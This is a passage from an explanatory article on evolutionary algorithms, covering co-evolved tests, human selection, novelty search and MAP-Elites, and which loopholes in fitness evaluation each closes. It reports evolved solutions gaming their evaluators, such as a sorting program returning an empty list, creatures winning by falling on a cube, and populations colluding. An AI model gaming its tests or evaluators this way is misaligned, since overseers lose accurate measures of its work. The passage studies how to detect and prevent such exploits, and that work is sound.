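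Keeping old opponents in an archive helps. If the archive contains one sequence of only edible items and one of only harmful items, a network that always eats and one that never eats each get half the items right, so selection favors neither over the other. But a network that eats until its first punishment would make only one mistake across the two sequences, so the archive also needs sequences that mix edible and harmful items.

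The second failure is a loss of useful gradient, which occurs when one side becomes too strong. If the test population evolves sequences in which the same item is food or poison at random, no network can beat chance. All networks then have about the same expected score, so selection cannot improve them. *Substitution of the Fittest* says this is more likely when the problem inherently favours one side.

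An experimenter might try to prevent impossible tests by also rewarding a test when candidates pass it, but this can lead to the third failure, collusion. A test then scores best when every candidate passes it, so both populations get perfect scores and the candidates no longer need to improve. As with "cheating", the word doesn't imply an agreement. Players in a game can reach the same result by making moves that let each other score, and a secret handshake could help them find partners that will do the same. Researchers call the outcome a mediocre stable state. Lehman and Stanley cite 1990s work on it by Jordan Pollack and colleagues, including Alan Blair and Sevan Ficici.

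A better reward for a test is the number of pairs of candidates it separates. If a share p of n candidates passes, the test separates

n²p(1 − p)

pairs. With ten candidates, a test that five of them pass separates 25 pairs, one that nine pass separates 9, and one that all or none pass separates none. Trivial and impossible tests therefore earn nothing. A test can still separate candidates on something irrelevant, however. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* warns more generally that opponents that merely change over time don't guarantee progress.

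Co-evolution can remove an unintended cue such as a predictable order, but it works only within the rules the experimenter has written. The sorting program that returned an empty list would pass on any input a test population could produce, because an empty list is never out of order. In Sims's contest, evolving opponents likewise did not stop some creatures from winning the cube by falling on it.

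### Letting people choose

A person can select the parents directly, as Picbreeder's users do. People can see that a tower falling over isn't walking, so human selection can close loopholes that nobody has managed to rule out with a formula. Woolley and Stanley cite Picbreeder and novelty search when they ask whether setting an objective in advance has a hidden drawback.

Human selection is slow. Novelty search needed about 35,000 evaluations to solve the hard maze, which would take a person 98 hours at ten seconds each. At the same rate, the 40 million evaluations used to build the six-legged robot's map would take almost 13 years without a break. People also miss exploits that look like the intended behaviour.

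Experimenters can reduce the work people have to do by letting software do most of the selection. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) combines human choices with novelty search in a deceptive maze. Lehman and colleagues describe a team that evolved dance music by scoring short samples on their resemblance to number-one hits. A musician then chose which samples to use, so a high score alone was not enough. This approach depends on the software producing something worth choosing, because if an exploit has already taken over, the person can only reject everything.

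### Which routes the methods close

The methods differ in how directly they affect gaming.

| Method | Route closed | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective selection | A poor measure, if another measure counts against the exploit | Mostly about trade-offs and getting stuck | An exploit that leads on one measure survives |
| Lexicase selection | None fully, but one faulty test has less influence | Often solves more problems than tournaments | Candidates that pass every test without doing the task |
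| Novelty search | None | Solved the hard maze in 39 runs of 40, against 3 | Easy but useless novelty |
| MAP-Elites | None, but some exploits stay in their own cells | About 13,000 gaits, and two loopholes exposed | Exploits that work in every cell |
| Co-evolved tests | Unintended channels that new tests can disrupt | Some successes and well-known failures | Cycling, lost gradient, collusion and faulty rules |
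| Human selection | Poor measures with visible results | Individual cases | Slow, and blind to hidden faults |

Novelty search and MAP-Elites may be most useful against gaming when they are used to find loopholes before the main search begins. An engineer could run MAP-Elites on a new simulator, watch the winner in each cell and repair the evaluator before selecting for performance alone. If the six-legged robot's grid used three values per foot instead of five, it would have 729 cells, and one person could watch ten seconds of every winner in about two hours.
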